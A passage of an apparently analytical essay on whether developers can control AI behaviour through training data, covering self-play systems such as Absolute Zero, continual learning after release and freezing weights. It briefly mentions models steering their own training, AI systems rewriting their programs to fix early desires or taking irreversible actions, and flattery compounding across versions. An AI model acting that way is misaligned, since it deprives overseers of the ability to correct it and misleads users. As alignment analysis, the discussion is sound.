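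AlphaZero learned chess through self-play. Its programmers supplied the rules, including a test for checkmate, and the program produced every game it learned from. Nobody could have vetted those games in advance. The programmers controlled its behaviour through the rules and the reward, which worked well because the rules of chess define winning exactly.

Language models can now generate their own exercises too. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had pretrained models each invent programming problems and then solve them, while ordinary software checked the answers. The model earned one reward for each correct solution and another for inventing problems of a suitable difficulty. This second reward was 1 minus the proportion of attempts that succeeded, except that a problem the model always or never solved earned nothing. If the model solved a problem in two attempts out of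 eight, inventing it earned 0.75. A stronger model that solved the same problem every time would earn nothing for inventing it and would have to find a harder one, so the training content depends on the learner by design.

The starting model made a large difference. A model with 7 billion weights that had already specialised in code began 3.6 points behind its general-purpose counterpart in mathematics but finished 0.7 points ahead. Among the code models, larger ones also gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The models that gained more might have learned more from similar problems, or they might have invented better problems. Developers could find out by training one model on the problems that another had invented.

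Zhao and colleagues also noticed that a version based on Llama 3.1 occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment" and saw as a reason for more safety work. The observation isn't evidence that self-chosen problems caused this reasoning, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human text.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) removes the human text as well. It trains two networks, a generator and a learner, which both start with random weights. The generator writes short computer programs, each program produces a string of bytes, and the learner practises predicting those bytes. The generator gets a reward when its programs teach the learner something that builds on what the learner has recently been learning. The researchers had first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict,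 but a generator could then earn a high reward by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing.

As the researchers used more computing power, the learner improved steadily at predicting real text, images, speech and music, although it had never trained on any of them. It improved much more slowly when they drew programs from a fixed distribution instead of letting the generator adapt. Cowsik and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and they used some real text and DNA data to choose settings such as the learning rate. They expect the learner to pick up general patterns such as copying and repetition, not particular facts. This fits Drexler's claim that no learner can guess the vocabulary of Chinese, but it also means a system can acquire general skills from data that no person selected.

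This kind of feedback doesn't always lead to runaway growth. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero, in which one copy of a language model sets problems for another, stopped improving after a few rounds. We would expect this from a loop in which bc is less than 1, though R-Zero could have stalled for other reasons.

A defender of premise 6 can reply that people still control the content indirectly. They choose the programming language, the software that checks answers and the rule for rewarding new problems, and they can filter whatever the system generates. This may often be enough for safety. But the reward rule is part of the learner, so controlling data this way requires designing the learner carefully, which separability was supposed to make unnecessary.

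### Learning after release

Byrnes argues that premise 6 will fail for any brain-like AI that keeps learning after its release. Its programmers can choose its "childhood" but not the world it will work in afterwards. It will settle into habits that suit its reward function in that world, as he thinks children do when they grow up. So he suggests, as a starting point, that developers mostly forget about the childhood environment.

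The Dickens and Flynn model gives the same result if early training is treated as a temporary advantage and the reward function as a permanent one. The effect of early training halves each round, while the effect of the reward function keeps growing. This could also help developers, because a system with a well-designed reward function might recover from poor early data.

Byrnes thinks his starting point is oversimplified, partly because an AI system might take irreversible actions early on, or change its own program so that its early desires become permanent. Its first training would then matter a great deal.

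Controlling the flow of outside information wouldn't be enough either. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with only pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. He divides this kind of progress into producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. In mathematics, an AI system can select ideas with proof-checking software. No such software exists for law or military strategy, so a system working alone in those fields would have to rely on its own sense of which ideas are plausible. That sense is part of the learner, and it would determine what the system learns from next.

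New ideas also create situations that the original training never covered. People evolved a liking for sweet food long before anyone invented ice cream. An AI system's inventions could likewise give it options that its developers hadn't thought of when they chose its data.

### Freezing released systems

The obvious reply, in line with Drexler's proposals, is that developers can freeze a system's weights before release and do all further training centrally. Publicly available language models mostly worked this way when Byrnes wrote about the mathematicians. They could build on new ideas only within a single context window (the text a model can process at one time) or when their developers retrained them.

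Developers publish little about what goes into each training run, so it is harder to say how closely commercial practice follows this in 2026. Freezing the weights also leaves some of the feedback in place, because a frozen model can still learn from its prompt. If it writes notes and reads them in later sessions, its own past behaviour becomes part of what it learns from.

A model can also affect the training data of later versions. Suppose the way people rate answers adds 4 percentage points to each new version's rate of flattery, and training on conversations with the previous version carries over half of that version's rate. The rate will be 4 percent in the first version, 6 percent in the second and 7 percent in the third, and will approach 8 percent, even though no version changes after its release. Because developers train each version centrally, they have a chance to notice this and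 remove the conversations, but only if they look for it. Researchers have also reported language models changing their behaviour during training in apparent attempts to influence how it changes them.

Even a centrally trained system may choose its own training data. *Absolute Zero* and the experiment by Cowsik and colleagues both took place entirely under the researchers' control, yet the systems produced the examples. Zhao and colleagues expect this approach to become more attractive, because good human-made problems are scarce and a system that surpasses people may have little left to learn from them.

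Freezing has a drawback too, since a system that can't learn on the job will be less useful for work that changes from week to week. Byrnes expects that even if careful developers accept this drawback, less careful ones will eventually release systems that keep learning.
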